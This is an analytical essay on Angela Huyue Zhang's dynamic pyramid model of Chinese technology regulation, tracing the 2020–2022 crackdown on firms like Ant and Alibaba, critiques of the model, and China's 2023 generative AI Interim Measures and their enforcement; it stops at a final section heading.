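# Angela Huyue Zhang's dynamic pyramid model of Chinese technology and AI regulation

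## The 2020–2022 crackdown and the origins of Zhang's model

Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor at the University of Southern California who studies how the Chinese state regulates technology companies. In *High Wire* (2024), she argues that China's top-down political system leads officials to leave an industry alone for years, then punish it hard, then ease off once the damage becomes clear. She calls this account the dynamic pyramid model, and it describes regulation as hierarchical in its structure, volatile in its process and fragile in its outcomes. She developed the model from what the press called the tech crackdown, the campaign that Chinese authorities ran against the country's largest internet companies between late 2020 and spring 2022.

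Zhang came to the subject through competition law. She studied at Peking University, earned three law degrees at the University of Chicago, and practised antitrust law at Cleary Gottlieb, according to a profile in The Wire China (2021). Her 2024 curriculum vitae lists posts at King's College London and then at the University of Hong Kong, where she directed the centre for Chinese law until she moved to California in 2024. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, she said that the crackdown showed the same rivalry between agencies that she knew from Chinese antitrust policy. That familiarity let her write the book quickly. She began in early 2022, when the government signalled that it was easing the crackdown, and finished the manuscript eighteen months later.

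Yan (2025), in a review also titled *High Wire*, outlines the book. Three chapters present the model, three apply it to antitrust, data and labour regulation, and two cover self-regulation by the platforms. The last part compares China with the United States and the European Union, assesses the crackdown's effects and ends with generative AI. Yan mainly regrets that Zhang gave very little space to the more than 1,000 Chinese court judgments she collected involving the platforms.

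### The institutions

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, headed by Xi Jinping, holds the highest authority in this system. Ministries and agencies answer to that leadership, and their officials' careers depend on how their superiors appraise them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which dates from 2014 and is also a Party body, regulates online content and data. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has been the competition authority since 2018, when it took over antitrust enforcement from three other agencies. It also oversees consumer protection, advertising and pricing.

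The state planning agency, called the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), is responsible for promoting industrial growth, and so is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Zhang told The Wire China that both belong to a pro-growth camp that competes with the CAC over technology policy. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also matters because the crackdown began in finance.

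### What happened

Most of the following dates come from Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, an article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*.

- 3 November 2020: The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the share offering of Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, two days before its debut. It would have been the largest such offering in the world. Ten days earlier Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, had attacked Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai.
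- 24 December 2020: SAMR announced an investigation of Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and those of rivals. In April 2021 it fined the company almost $2.8 billion.
- 2 July 2021: The CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi had listed its shares in New York. It also ordered app stores to remove the Didi app. By the end of the year the company had announced that it would leave the New York exchange.
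- July 2021: SAMR blocked a merger of two game-streaming platforms and made the music arm of Tencent, owner of the messaging app WeChat, give up its exclusive licences. With six ministries, it also issued guidelines on pay and conditions for delivery couriers.
- October 2021: SAMR fined the food-delivery company Meituan, which brought the total for Alibaba and Meituan to $3.3 billion.
- Early 2022: The government signalled that it was easing.

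The campaign also reached private tutoring and, according to Deccan Herald, real estate and video games. Zhang dates the end of the crackdown to early 2022, when the policy signal changed, which makes it about eighteen months long. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*, date the end to July 2023, when regulators fined Ant and Tencent. The Ant case, which had started the campaign, thus closed more than a year after the policy change that Zhang treats as the end.

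Estimates of the losses differ by about a factor of two because they cover different companies and periods. The lower figure, $1.1 trillion, comes from Inquirer Business' *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023) and covers the Hong Kong-listed shares of five companies (Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com) from November 2020 to July 2023. Zhang gives a figure of $2 trillion, from a peak in early 2021 to March 2022. This is close to a Bloomberg count, published in The Citizen, of $2.1 trillion lost across all members of the Hang Seng Tech Index, a gauge of technology companies listed in Hong Kong, since its record high in February 2021. Fortune (2022) had reported a loss of $1.6 trillion for the same index in February 2022, so a substantial part of the total came in the final weeks.

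The higher figure starts from a peak three months after the Ant offering collapsed, so it includes the loss of gains made after the crackdown began. Neither figure isolates the effect of regulation, and some of the fall would probably have happened without the crackdown. The South China Morning Post (2022) linked the March 2022 rout to Covid-19 outbreaks and China's position on the war in Ukraine as well as to the crackdown. The Citizen also mentions the slowing economy and the risk that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies.

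### Explanations that Zhang found incomplete

Many Western news outlets attributed the Ant decision to Jack Ma's speech, saying that he had insulted senior leaders and they had retaliated. As the campaign spread, commentators added a wider motive, the Party's wish to control private business. The China scholars Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette pointed out that inequality and gaps in regulation had existed for years, and suggested that Xi's administration launched the campaign ahead of the 2022 Party congress so that officials could "demonstrate their loyalty and competence". Commentators more sympathetic to the government thought it was correcting the excesses of big companies faster than Western governments had.

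Zhang thinks both camps are partly right. She told The Wire China that the idea of a deliberate assault on private business is "overly simplistic", because in each case the authorities had legitimate reasons to act. Earlier events partly support her view. The central bank was drafting tighter rules for financial technology companies in 2018, two years before Ma spoke, and JD.com had accused Alibaba of forcing exclusivity on merchants as early as 2015.

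This evidence shows that the regulators' concerns were real and predated the speech. It doesn't answer Naughton and Blanchette's questions about why the leadership acted when it did and why a dispute about one lender grew into a campaign against a whole sector. Zhang conceded to Hendrix that the Ant affair persuaded top leaders that the sector was getting out of control, and that the broader campaign was therefore partly political, but she still thinks "genuine regulatory concern" drove most of it. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, instead sees the crackdown as a planned and lasting change, which he calls rectification.

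Zhang starts by distinguishing why China regulates from how it regulates. She sees little unusual in its reasons. American authorities were suing Google, Facebook and Amazon in the same period, and the European Commission was proposing new obligations for large platforms. In her view, China stands out for how it regulates, with years of tolerance followed by a reversal within months.

The Alibaba case illustrates Zhang's point. SAMR finished its investigation in four months, though large cases of this type can take years, and Alibaba thanked the regulator for the fine. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge dismissed two antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021. Chinese agencies can also punish companies without a legal finding. SAMR announced the Alibaba investigation in a single sentence on its website, and by Zhang's account the company lost more than $100 billion in market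 value the next day. That was over thirty times the eventual fine, and the shares rose when SAMR imposed it.

The distinction is not entirely clear, though. Zhang's article also describes officials using the campaign to push companies into lowering merchants' fees, to steer investment towards strategic technology and to draw share listings away from New York. These reasons for regulating go well beyond the usual aims of American antitrust law.

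### The HAPPY model

*Agility Over Stability*, which Zhang wrote while the campaign was still running, contains the forerunner of the dynamic pyramid. Its five elements, whose initials spell HAPPY, are a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that must yelp to be heard. Hierarchy is the dominant element because it describes the whole process, while each of the others describes one group of players. Zhang regards these groups' traits as partly a product of the hierarchy.

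The leaders at the top have great power but little specialist knowledge, so they delegate, and the agencies below them look for a signal before they act. The leaders also adapt their priorities. In Zhang's account, their legitimacy rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism, and the weight of each changes over time. When growth slowed after 2008, they came to see online platforms as a new source of growth. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched a plan called Internet Plus in 2015 to spread digital technology through older industries, and its annual reports from 2018 to 2020 promised a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms. Later, with debts high and relations with the United States worsening, leaders gave more weight to stability and nationalism.

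Regulators are parochial because each agency guards its own territory and avoids trouble that might bring blame. One harmful result was the delay in regulating peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched private lenders with borrowers. No agency was clearly in charge of it. The number of platforms rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, but regulators did not issue a full set of rules until 2016. By then Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, had turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan.

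Zhang calls Chinese technology companies "pliant", a term that for her includes actively trying to influence regulation. They rarely fight an agency in court, but they lobby hard, often through well-connected investors, former officials and academics. While legislators were drafting the e-commerce law of 2018, the companies funded scholars' projects and took their case as far as Xi, and the final text dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties on platforms. They kept some of this influence even during the crackdown. In November 2020 SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines that would have let it pursue difficult cases without defining the market that a company dominates. The final version left that provision out.

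Platform users and workers have the least say. Their individual claims are usually too small to justify a formal complaint, and censorship limits other forms of protest, so the leadership tends to notice grievances only when they attract wide attention. For example, Didi closed its carpooling service in 2018 after drivers murdered female passengers and the public was furious. One delivery driver set himself on fire in a dispute over compensation.

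All five elements involve the flow of information. While the leadership favours an industry, regulators have little reason to report bad news about it, and companies have every reason to keep it that way. Leaders therefore learn of problems late and respond by mobilising the whole bureaucracy at once. Zhang thought the pattern extended beyond technology and cited China's early handling of Covid-19, when local officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the central leadership imposed drastic controls. The framework explains why problems build up better than it predicts when a crackdown will begin, which in 2020 depended on one entrepreneur's decision to give a speech.

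For the book, Zhang reduced the five elements to three properties: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She kept hierarchy and broadened it to include the traits of the different players. Volatility was already the subject of the article. Fragility is new, although the article's conclusion had outlined the idea. Zhang wrote there that the regulatory swings created risks for society and investors, and that the harm might lead regulators to relax.

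### The high wire

The book's title comes from the political scientist Andrew Nathan. Twenty years after the Tiananmen protests, Nathan (2009) argued in *Authoritarian Impermanence* that democracies survive lost wars, economic slumps and unpopular leaders because they have open dissent, the rule of law and a way to replace leaders without replacing the system. China lacks these, he wrote, so its regime "must perform constantly like a team of acrobats on a high wire".

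Zhang turned Nathan's team of acrobats into a human pyramid crossing a tightrope, with the Party leadership at the top and the public at the base. Nathan was writing about whether the regime would survive, and he warned that it "cannot afford to slip". In Zhang's version the acrobats slip quite often, and she sets out to explain why each attempt to regain balance tends to cause the next stumble.

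## How the dynamic pyramid works: hierarchy, volatility and fragility

In Zhang's model, hierarchy means that power runs down from the Party leaders through the regulators to companies and the people who use their platforms or work for them. Volatility means that enforcement swings from lax to harsh and back. Fragility means that these swings have harmful results, such as the loss of investors' trust, which create the conditions for the next intervention. The book's abstract calls these results "potential outcomes", so the model allows for interventions that do less damage.

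Zhang told Hendrix that systems theory, which treats the world as a complex set of connected parts, inspired the model. She holds that hierarchy, volatility and fragility cause one another. That claim needs more evidence than the claim that Chinese regulation has all three properties.

### The four tiers

In Zhang's 2022 article, the players in each tier have different aims and knowledge, and the people who feel a problem first have the least power to stop it.

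| Tier | Wants | Knows | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Growth, stability and national strength, which sometimes conflict | Broad priorities, but little about particular products or markets | Redirect every agency and the state press at once |
| Regulators | Promotion, wider powers and freedom from blame | Their own field, often in detail | Write rules, investigate, summon executives and punish, with few challenges in court |
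| Companies | Profit, room to expand and protection from above | Their own products and risks | Lobby, exploit gaps between agencies, and comply fast when an order comes |
| Platform participants | Fair fees and pay, safety and privacy | The harm, at first hand | Complain, strike or cause an outcry, within the limits of censorship |

Chinese officials answer to their superiors and hardly at all to voters or courts. The Party appoints and appraises them through a system called the nomenklatura. Officials may look disloyal if they restrain an industry that the leaders are promoting, and doing nothing is usually safe until a scandal breaks. Zhang thinks Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more cautious because they feared that any initiative might turn out to be a mistake. Yan, citing the book, adds that local governments protected the large platforms.

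Bad news reaches the leaders slowly because regulators have reasons to withhold it, and what they do report may lose detail or accuracy at each level. Companies give politically connected investors early stakes, so an official who acts against a platform may cost a powerful family money. However, the leaders deliberately leave censorship of the public incomplete because they need some complaints from citizens to check on their own officials.

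The clearest example of inaction in Zhang's article concerns mergers. China restricts foreign investment in internet companies, and many of them got around the restriction by using a variable interest entity, in which an offshore company sells shares to foreigners and collects the Chinese business's profits by contract. Nobody knew whether this arrangement was legal, and no agency wanted to examine it because doing so might look like approval. Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority, which did not review a merger involving a variable interest entity until 2020.

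### From leniency to crackdown and back

Zhang derives the swings in enforcement from these incentives. The full sequence has six steps.

1. The leaders signal that they want an industry to grow.
2. Regulators hold back, companies lobby to keep it that way, and enforcement stays lax.
3. Harms build up. Users, rivals and regulators see them, but the leaders hear little.
4. A scandal or a confrontation brings the problem to the leaders, who order action.
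5. Agencies compete to show loyalty and to gain powers. Companies rarely resist and courts rarely intervene, so the agencies go too far.
6. The economic damage becomes clear, again after a delay, and the leaders relax the pressure.

Regulators consistently want to satisfy their superiors and protect their territory. The same motives lead them to do very little or a great deal, depending on the signal they receive. Zhang described this to The Wire China as a paradox of regulators "both doing too little and too much". This is the most useful idea in the model because it explains sudden reversals without assuming that anyone's character or beliefs have changed.

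### The Ant case

Ant earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services but presented itself as a technology company, and in 2020 it dropped the word "Financial" from its name. This helped it avoid financial rules and win a valuation of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. According to Zhang, banks provided almost 98% of the money for the loans that Ant arranged, so the company lost little if borrowers defaulted. The central bank wanted tighter rules because it would have had to deal with a collapse, but the securities regulator hurried the share offering through because Ant would bring prestige to Shanghai's new technology market.

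On 24 October 2020, Ma accused the state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality and called the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank regulation, a "club for the elderly". A newspaper affiliated with the central bank printed rebuttals on three days. Regulators took the matter to the top leadership, and on 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face the same rules, whatever they called themselves.

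On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and published a draft rule that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they issued jointly with a bank. Ant's share had been about 2%. The Shanghai exchange halted the offering the next day, citing the changed regulatory environment.

Other agencies then joined in. SAMR published its draft antitrust guidelines for platforms about a week later. In December the Politburo, the Party's senior decision-making body, made antitrust enforcement a priority, and SAMR opened its case against Alibaba. In January 2021 the central bank issued draft rules that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although it has no authority to enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law, which doesn't allow a break-up for abuse of dominance. When SAMR fined Alibaba in April, it attached sixteen requests on matters as varied as data protection and customer disputes. The agencies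 gained from the campaign. SAMR's antitrust bureau, for example, rose in rank and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150.

This rush of agencies fits the fifth step well, except that SAMR was much more restrained in its merger decisions than in its informal demands. It fined companies for failing to report past deals, but the law capped each fine at 500,000 yuan and SAMR reversed none of the deals. In July 2021, it blocked the merger of two game-streaming platforms but let Tencent buy the search engine Sogou without conditions.

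The evidence for the information deficit is weaker. Zhang relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report for her claim that regulators stopped withholding information about Ant after the speech. But the central bank had been openly issuing rules and drafts on financial technology, and the leadership had created Liu He's committee in 2017 to keep new financial products from escaping supervision. The leaders probably knew about the general risk, even if they had not grasped how large Ant had become. Ya-Wen Lei's *The Gilded Cage*, excerpted in The Wire China, presents the speech as giving Beijing a justification for acting. On that reading, the leaders had lacked a justification more than information, and the public record fits this at least as well as Zhang's account.

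### How one intervention prepares the next

Fragility shows first in how investors behave. In May 2021 the head of Meituan posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent. Investors took it as a complaint about the government, and the company lost $26 billion in market value in two days. Zhang gave The Wire China an example from December 2023, when a draft rule on video games caused a slump that the responsible agency had not expected. She regards the draft, much of which lawyers had already seen, as an isolated bureaucratic move.

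After such experiences, she argues, regulators become afraid to act. Problems then grow until the next crisis, which requires another harsh response. Zhang says in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* (The Strategist, 2024) that the crackdown brought in no new competitors and seems to have entrenched the dominant companies it had targeted, so the grounds for a future antitrust campaign remain.

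Yukyung Yeo of Kyung Hee University in Seoul, who reviewed the book for the journal *Pacific Affairs*, accepts this feedback loop and thinks it captures the causes of the crackdown. Unlike Zhang, however, she writes that the loss of market confidence serves to justify further intervention by the Party and the state. In Zhang's interviews, the loss of confidence first makes officials lenient, and they intervene again only after new harms have built up. Yeo's version therefore suggests that tight control will continue in the years after a crackdown, while Zhang's suggests a long period of neglect.

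The 2020–2022 case supports the claim about volatility because it contains one complete swing, from lax to harsh to lax. But a single swing can't establish whether the pattern is a loop. To show that, Zhang would need a second crackdown whose causes trace back to the first.

### Where the ideas come from

Zhang acknowledges that much of the model builds on earlier scholarship. Political scientists such as Kenneth Lieberthal and David Lampton had long described authority in China as fragmented, with ministries that bargain and compete. Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry traced the volatility of Chinese policy to the Party's years of guerrilla warfare, when its leaders had to improvise in dangerous and changing conditions. They argued that leaders continued to improvise after Mao and still use campaigns to break through bureaucratic routine.

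The sociologist Xueguang Zhou supplied the idea of a tightly coupled bureaucracy, whose parts all connect to a single centre and move together. Zhou thinks the coupling has tightened since about 2010. Zhang combines this idea with fragmented authority, though the two may seem contradictory. Agencies compete with one another, but because they all answer to the same superiors, they compete in whatever direction those superiors indicate.

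Zhang's own contribution is to include companies and the public and to follow information between the tiers. Her "hierarchy" leaves room for actors to do more than carry out orders. In Yeo's view, one of the book's main achievements is showing how decentralised technology regulation remains under Xi, with local governments, local courts and the platforms themselves all taking part.

### Why courts matter

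Zhang uses Zhou's distinction to explain why American policy changes more slowly. The United States has a loosely coupled system, which divides authority among federal, state and county governments. Its agencies have more independence, and the press can criticise them freely. Above all, companies often take agencies to court, whereas few Chinese companies use their right to sue. A regulator that wants to punish a large American company must expect to defend the decision before a judge, which takes time and discourages weak cases.

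This argument addresses the harshness of a crackdown but not the inaction that precedes it. Judges can stop an agency that goes too far, but they do much less about one that fails to act, and Zhang concedes that American regulators were also late to regulate their technology giants. Courts would therefore make a crackdown milder, but not necessarily earlier.

Chinese courts are more active in disputes between platforms and their users. Platforms settle most of these themselves, and Zhang told The Strategist that the courts have made this private dispute resolution more credible by working hard on the cases that reach them. Yan's complaint about the unused court judgments carries weight here. They include judgments in antitrust suits by competitors, consumers' claims and platforms' claims against borrowers. Zhang could have used them to test the book's suggestion that judges favour the large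 platforms, which is central to its account of the lowest tier. They would add less to the account of the crackdown, in which courts played little part.

### Party command and platform self-government

Yan also thinks Zhang uses the word "regulation" too loosely. She recalls from her research more than a decade ago that the police could take control of an online company by unplugging its broadband connection. Companies must now have Party branches, which she says directly control their main operations and decisions. She concludes that regulation in the Western sense has become largely redundant.

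Zhang partly anticipates this in her article, which describes the Chinese system as a departure from the Western norm of accountable agencies, consistent law and due process. She is more doubtful about the extent of Party control inside companies. She told The Wire China that "golden shares", small state holdings with a board seat, exist only in certain social media companies and serve mostly to control content. If the Party does direct companies from within, its leaders have a source of information that bypasses the regulators, and the information deficit in her model should be smaller than she believes.

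Yeo's main criticism is of Zhang's more hopeful argument that fear of the state has led platforms to spread out their internal decision-making to reduce conflict, and that authoritarian pressure can therefore make their self-government more democratic. Yeo replies that the companies are protecting themselves and have little concern for consumers. But Zhang names the same motive, so the dispute is about the effect. A company could give its users a real say for selfish reasons. A better test is whether users win decisions that cost the platform money, and whether they keep their role once the state eases its pressure.

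### Covid-19 and property

Zhang first applied her ideas to the early weeks of Covid-19 in Wuhan, and that case supports them well. She later told Hendrix that Covid policy as a whole followed the same course as technology regulation, from early laxity to severe lockdowns to a sudden end of restrictions, and she blamed the information deficit for this pattern.

The last stage is harder to explain in this way. *The Shanghai Lockdown and the Politics of Zero-Covid in China* (Yang, 2023) describes a two-month lockdown of China's wealthiest city that began at the end of March 2022. The harm was obvious, yet the national policy lasted until December. SinoInsider's *Political epidemic spreads in Shanghai* (2022) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Xi told senior colleagues China could not retreat from its approach even if growth slowed. The report relies on one anonymous source. If it is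 right, the leaders understood the economic cost and accepted it, so their priorities explain the delay in ending the policy better than ignorance does.

The Pardee Center (2024) describes the execution of zero-Covid as locally varied and "essentially fragmented", so local officials did not simply switch from lax to strict either. In *The Rule of Discourse*, Kaiping Zhang analysed social media posts by state news outlets and found that their language explained nearly as much of the variation in strictness as all socio-economic factors combined. Commanding language secured local compliance, while looser guidance left room for flexibility. This supports the claim that officials watch for signals from above, but also suggests that leaders can adjust those signals quite finely.

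Property more closely resembles the technology case. The government let developers borrow heavily for years, then restricted their debts in 2020. *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026) describes what followed as a prolonged crisis of defaults and falling demand, which fits the idea of fragility. The Taipei Times (2022) noted that the Party had a history of backing away from property reforms. That looks like the swing Zhang describes, but it also means the leaders had long known about the problem and had hesitated because fixing it would hurt.

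The government has also introduced new rules rather than simply returning to leniency. Jamestown Foundation's *The Policy–Reality Gap in the PRC's Property 'New Model'* lists rules that give each development its own company and lead bank and favour the sale of finished homes, although it finds that local practice often falls short of them. In both extensions, the evidence supports the pattern of swings better than it supports the claim that an information deficit causes them.

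### What would count against the model

The model would be weakened if an agency disciplined a favoured industry early and steadily, without waiting for a signal. It would also be weakened by a campaign in which agencies could have extended their powers but chose not to. Evidence that leaders received full and prompt reports and still delayed would undermine the information-deficit explanation in particular, and both the Ant case and the end of zero-Covid come close to this.

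The model is hard to test mainly because it is vague about timing. Zhang doesn't say how long a lenient phase should last or how much harm should end it, so a supporter can always describe a quiet decade as the time before the next crackdown. A stricter version would specify in advance what would signal a crackdown. The State Council's annual reports, from which regulators supposedly take their lead, would not have worked as that signal in 2020. The May report still recommended tolerance, and the campaign began less than six months later.

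## Zhang's case that China's generative AI rules favour development

Generative AI reached China while the government was trying to repair the economic damage of the crackdown, so Zhang's model would predict lenient regulation. The government's first steps seemed strict, however. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant to keep it off their platforms. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, which Zhang describes as the first comprehensive proposal of its kind in any country. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023.

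In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper, Zhang argues that China's generative AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to investors, officials and judges that the leadership wants the industry to grow. Many observers had expected the rules to hold Chinese companies back, but Zhang thinks the government had good reasons to be lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports had sharpened the rivalry between the two countries, the Chinese economy was weak, and AI had not yet caused enough harm to threaten political stability.

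### Law as a signal

The paper's theory comes from the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Lawyers usually explain obedience to the law by fear of punishment or respect for legitimate authority. McAdams adds the expressive power of law, which works in two ways. A law can coordinate people by giving them a focal point, a choice that each person expects the others to make. Drivers keep to one side of the road largely for this reason, even when no police are around. A law can also convey information, such as how much political support a policy has, and people then adjust their behaviour.

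Zhang believes that both effects are unusually strong in China. Agencies and courts answer to their superiors, so when a law is vague they look for signs of the leaders' current policy. Even an omission can be a sign. A 2015 draft of the foreign investment law would have restricted the variable interest entities through which internet companies raise money abroad. The law passed in 2019 did not mention them, and many investors took that as permission. A law is also a more credible signal than a policy statement because rival agencies usually have to agree on it first. A new rule can also prompt the whole bureaucracy to act, as the draft rules on online lending and platform monopolies did in November 2020.

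The theory explains how a rule can have effects far beyond its penalties, but as that last example shows, these may frighten an industry as easily as encourage it. Zhang therefore needs separate evidence that the Interim Measures were encouraging. She also accepts that interim rules commit the government to very little, which weakens the signal in the long run. The e-commerce law of 2018 supports that caution. Zhang says its final text, which left out most of the draft's eight provisions on data protection, sent a strong pro-growth signal, yet the crackdown began about two years later.

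### How the draft changed

Zhang's best evidence is the difference between the April draft and the final text. The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' English version of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and AGORA's archived copy of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

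| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
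| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
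| Misconduct by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics | Act against illegal activity only, with warnings and limits as milder options |
| Sanctions where other laws are silent | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | The same, without the fines |

The change to the accuracy requirement probably mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, so no provider could have guaranteed that its output was true. Zhang describes the new standard as closer to negligence, under which a provider is at fault only if it fails to take proper care. Dropping the three-month deadline also spared providers potentially large training costs.

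Some of the other changes are smaller than they look. In English translation, the draft covers research and development in their own right, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the final version spelled out a limit that the draft already contained. The final version dropped the draft's fine, but the maximum of about $14,000 would have meant little to Baidu or Alibaba. Regulators kept the power to suspend a service, which would affect those companies far more. Both versions also allow penalties under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The final version added a duty to report illegal output to the authorities.

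The rules on political content hardly softened. Both the draft and the final text require output to conform to core socialist values and prohibit subversion and separatism. The final text no longer mentions upsetting the economic order, but it adds harming the nation's image. It also drops a ban on profiling users from what they type, but keeps their right to have personal data corrected or deleted. Zhang's statement that the rules have little protective value is therefore somewhat too strong, though she is right that many provisions repeat existing law. The ban on infringing intellectual property in training data, for instance, does not define infringement.

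Article 3 of the rules provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and Zhang expects this wording to discourage agencies and courts from being strict. The State Council used the same phrase for internet platforms until 2020, so although it is good evidence of what the government wanted in 2023, it doesn't reliably indicate how long the leniency would last.

### The ministries and the CAC

The CAC issued the draft alone, while seven agencies signed the final rules. Zhang infers that supporters of AI development had gained the upper hand after hard negotiations. She notes that three of the signatories, the NDRC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology, promote the industry. The final rules also cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, and the science ministry is that law's main administrator.

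The signatures are weaker evidence than the text. The remaining signatories were the education ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and the last two have their own reasons to want control over content. Joint signing was not new either, since the MIIT and the police ministry had signed the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, although the NDRC and the science ministry had not. Zhang offers no account from anyone involved in the negotiations. The CAC had invited public comments on the draft, and objections from companies and scholars could have produced many of the same changes.

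Yeo finds *High Wire*'s account of the CAC paradoxical. The book presents the agency as a politically powerful "supra-regulator", but also says that it "wrestles with a scarcity of capacity and resources" compared with older ministries. Yeo asks whether a body so close to the Party can really lack regulatory capacity.

The CAC can be politically powerful and still lack technical capacity. Its authority comes from a Party commission that Xi chairs, so companies and other agencies have good reason to obey it, but assessing hundreds of language models takes specialists and time. A shortage of staff creates a difficulty for Zhang's argument because it would delay companies that need the CAC's approval. It would also give the CAC a practical reason to simplify its procedures, whether or not the leadership wanted to favour the industry.

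Yeo also doubts Zhang's prediction that American caution about regulating AI will make China cautious too. Yeo cites the CAC's tight control of online content and Xi's remark in 2014 that there is "no national security without cybersecurity".

### Approvals and enforcement

On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, 11 companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan, received approval to offer their services to the public. By January 2024, more than 40 models and related applications had approval. Lawyers and legal scholars told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies now only had to register their security assessment with a local CAC office. She concludes that licensing had not seriously impeded the major companies.

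Prior approval is still a heavy requirement, and Zhang says China is the only country to have imposed it on generative AI services. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and the filing of algorithms but doesn't mention a licence, so the approval step seems to come from how the CAC handles these procedures. If so, the CAC can tighten or relax the requirement without changing the law, which makes the early leniency easy to reverse.

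Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models. Only about one in six had approval. Zhang treats the gap as a sign that much AI activity escapes oversight, but the unapproved models could equally have been waiting for approval. The ratio doesn't show which reading is right, since many of these models may have been for internal or business use and needed no approval.

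Later figures support Zhang's case. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Completed filings therefore rose from an average of 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter procedure, in which a product that only calls an already filed model registers with a local office. The easing that the lawyers described in 2023 has thus become a regular part of the system.

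The market has grown quickly under these rules. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reports 602 million users in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. This doesn't show whether growth would have been faster without the filing system. The system can be quite detailed. For example, Yicai (2026) reported in November that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

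Approvals are only part of enforcement. Zhang wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement. The authorities have since become more active. According to the July 2026 issue of *Artificial Intelligence Monthly*, a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items in the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications. Since there were still only about 2,200 filed and registered services in October, most of the targets must have been outside the register, and they were probably small products more often than the leading developers' main services.

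The campaign partly fits Zhang's view that the state is strict about content. Other enforcement has gone further. Merits & Tree's February 2026 issue reports that SAMR had published five "typical cases" of unfair competition in AI. Chinese agencies publish such cases to guide others, so this is a good example of expressive law, but here the signal was a warning.

### *Li v. Liu* and the courts

Zhang's main judicial example is *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided on 27 November 2023. Li had made an image with the AI program Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for using it online. The court held that copyright could protect the image because Li had chosen and arranged the prompts and settings with enough originality. It treated the program as a tool, like a camera. The US Copyright Office and American courts have usually refused protection for such images, even when a person put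 considerable work into them.

The presiding judge, Ge Zhu, said in an interview that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI creatively and so help the technology develop. This supports Zhang's claim that judges pay attention to industrial policy. In *China's short-sighted AI regulation* (2023), Zhang describes the ruling as part of a wider Chinese effort to overtake the United States in AI. She thinks the ruling could backfire by bringing a surge of lawsuits and discouraging human artists, whose work AI companies need as training data.

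The case is a narrow basis for a claim about the courts in general, because it was a dispute between two people over one picture. It didn't decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work or whether they are liable for what their models produce. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, describe the case law as "not entirely conclusive", although courts tend to require sufficient human input before they grant copyright. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI company liable for generating images that infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Zhang's claim that AI companies had escaped liability therefore holds for at most the first months of the Interim Measures.

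### Strict on content, lenient elsewhere

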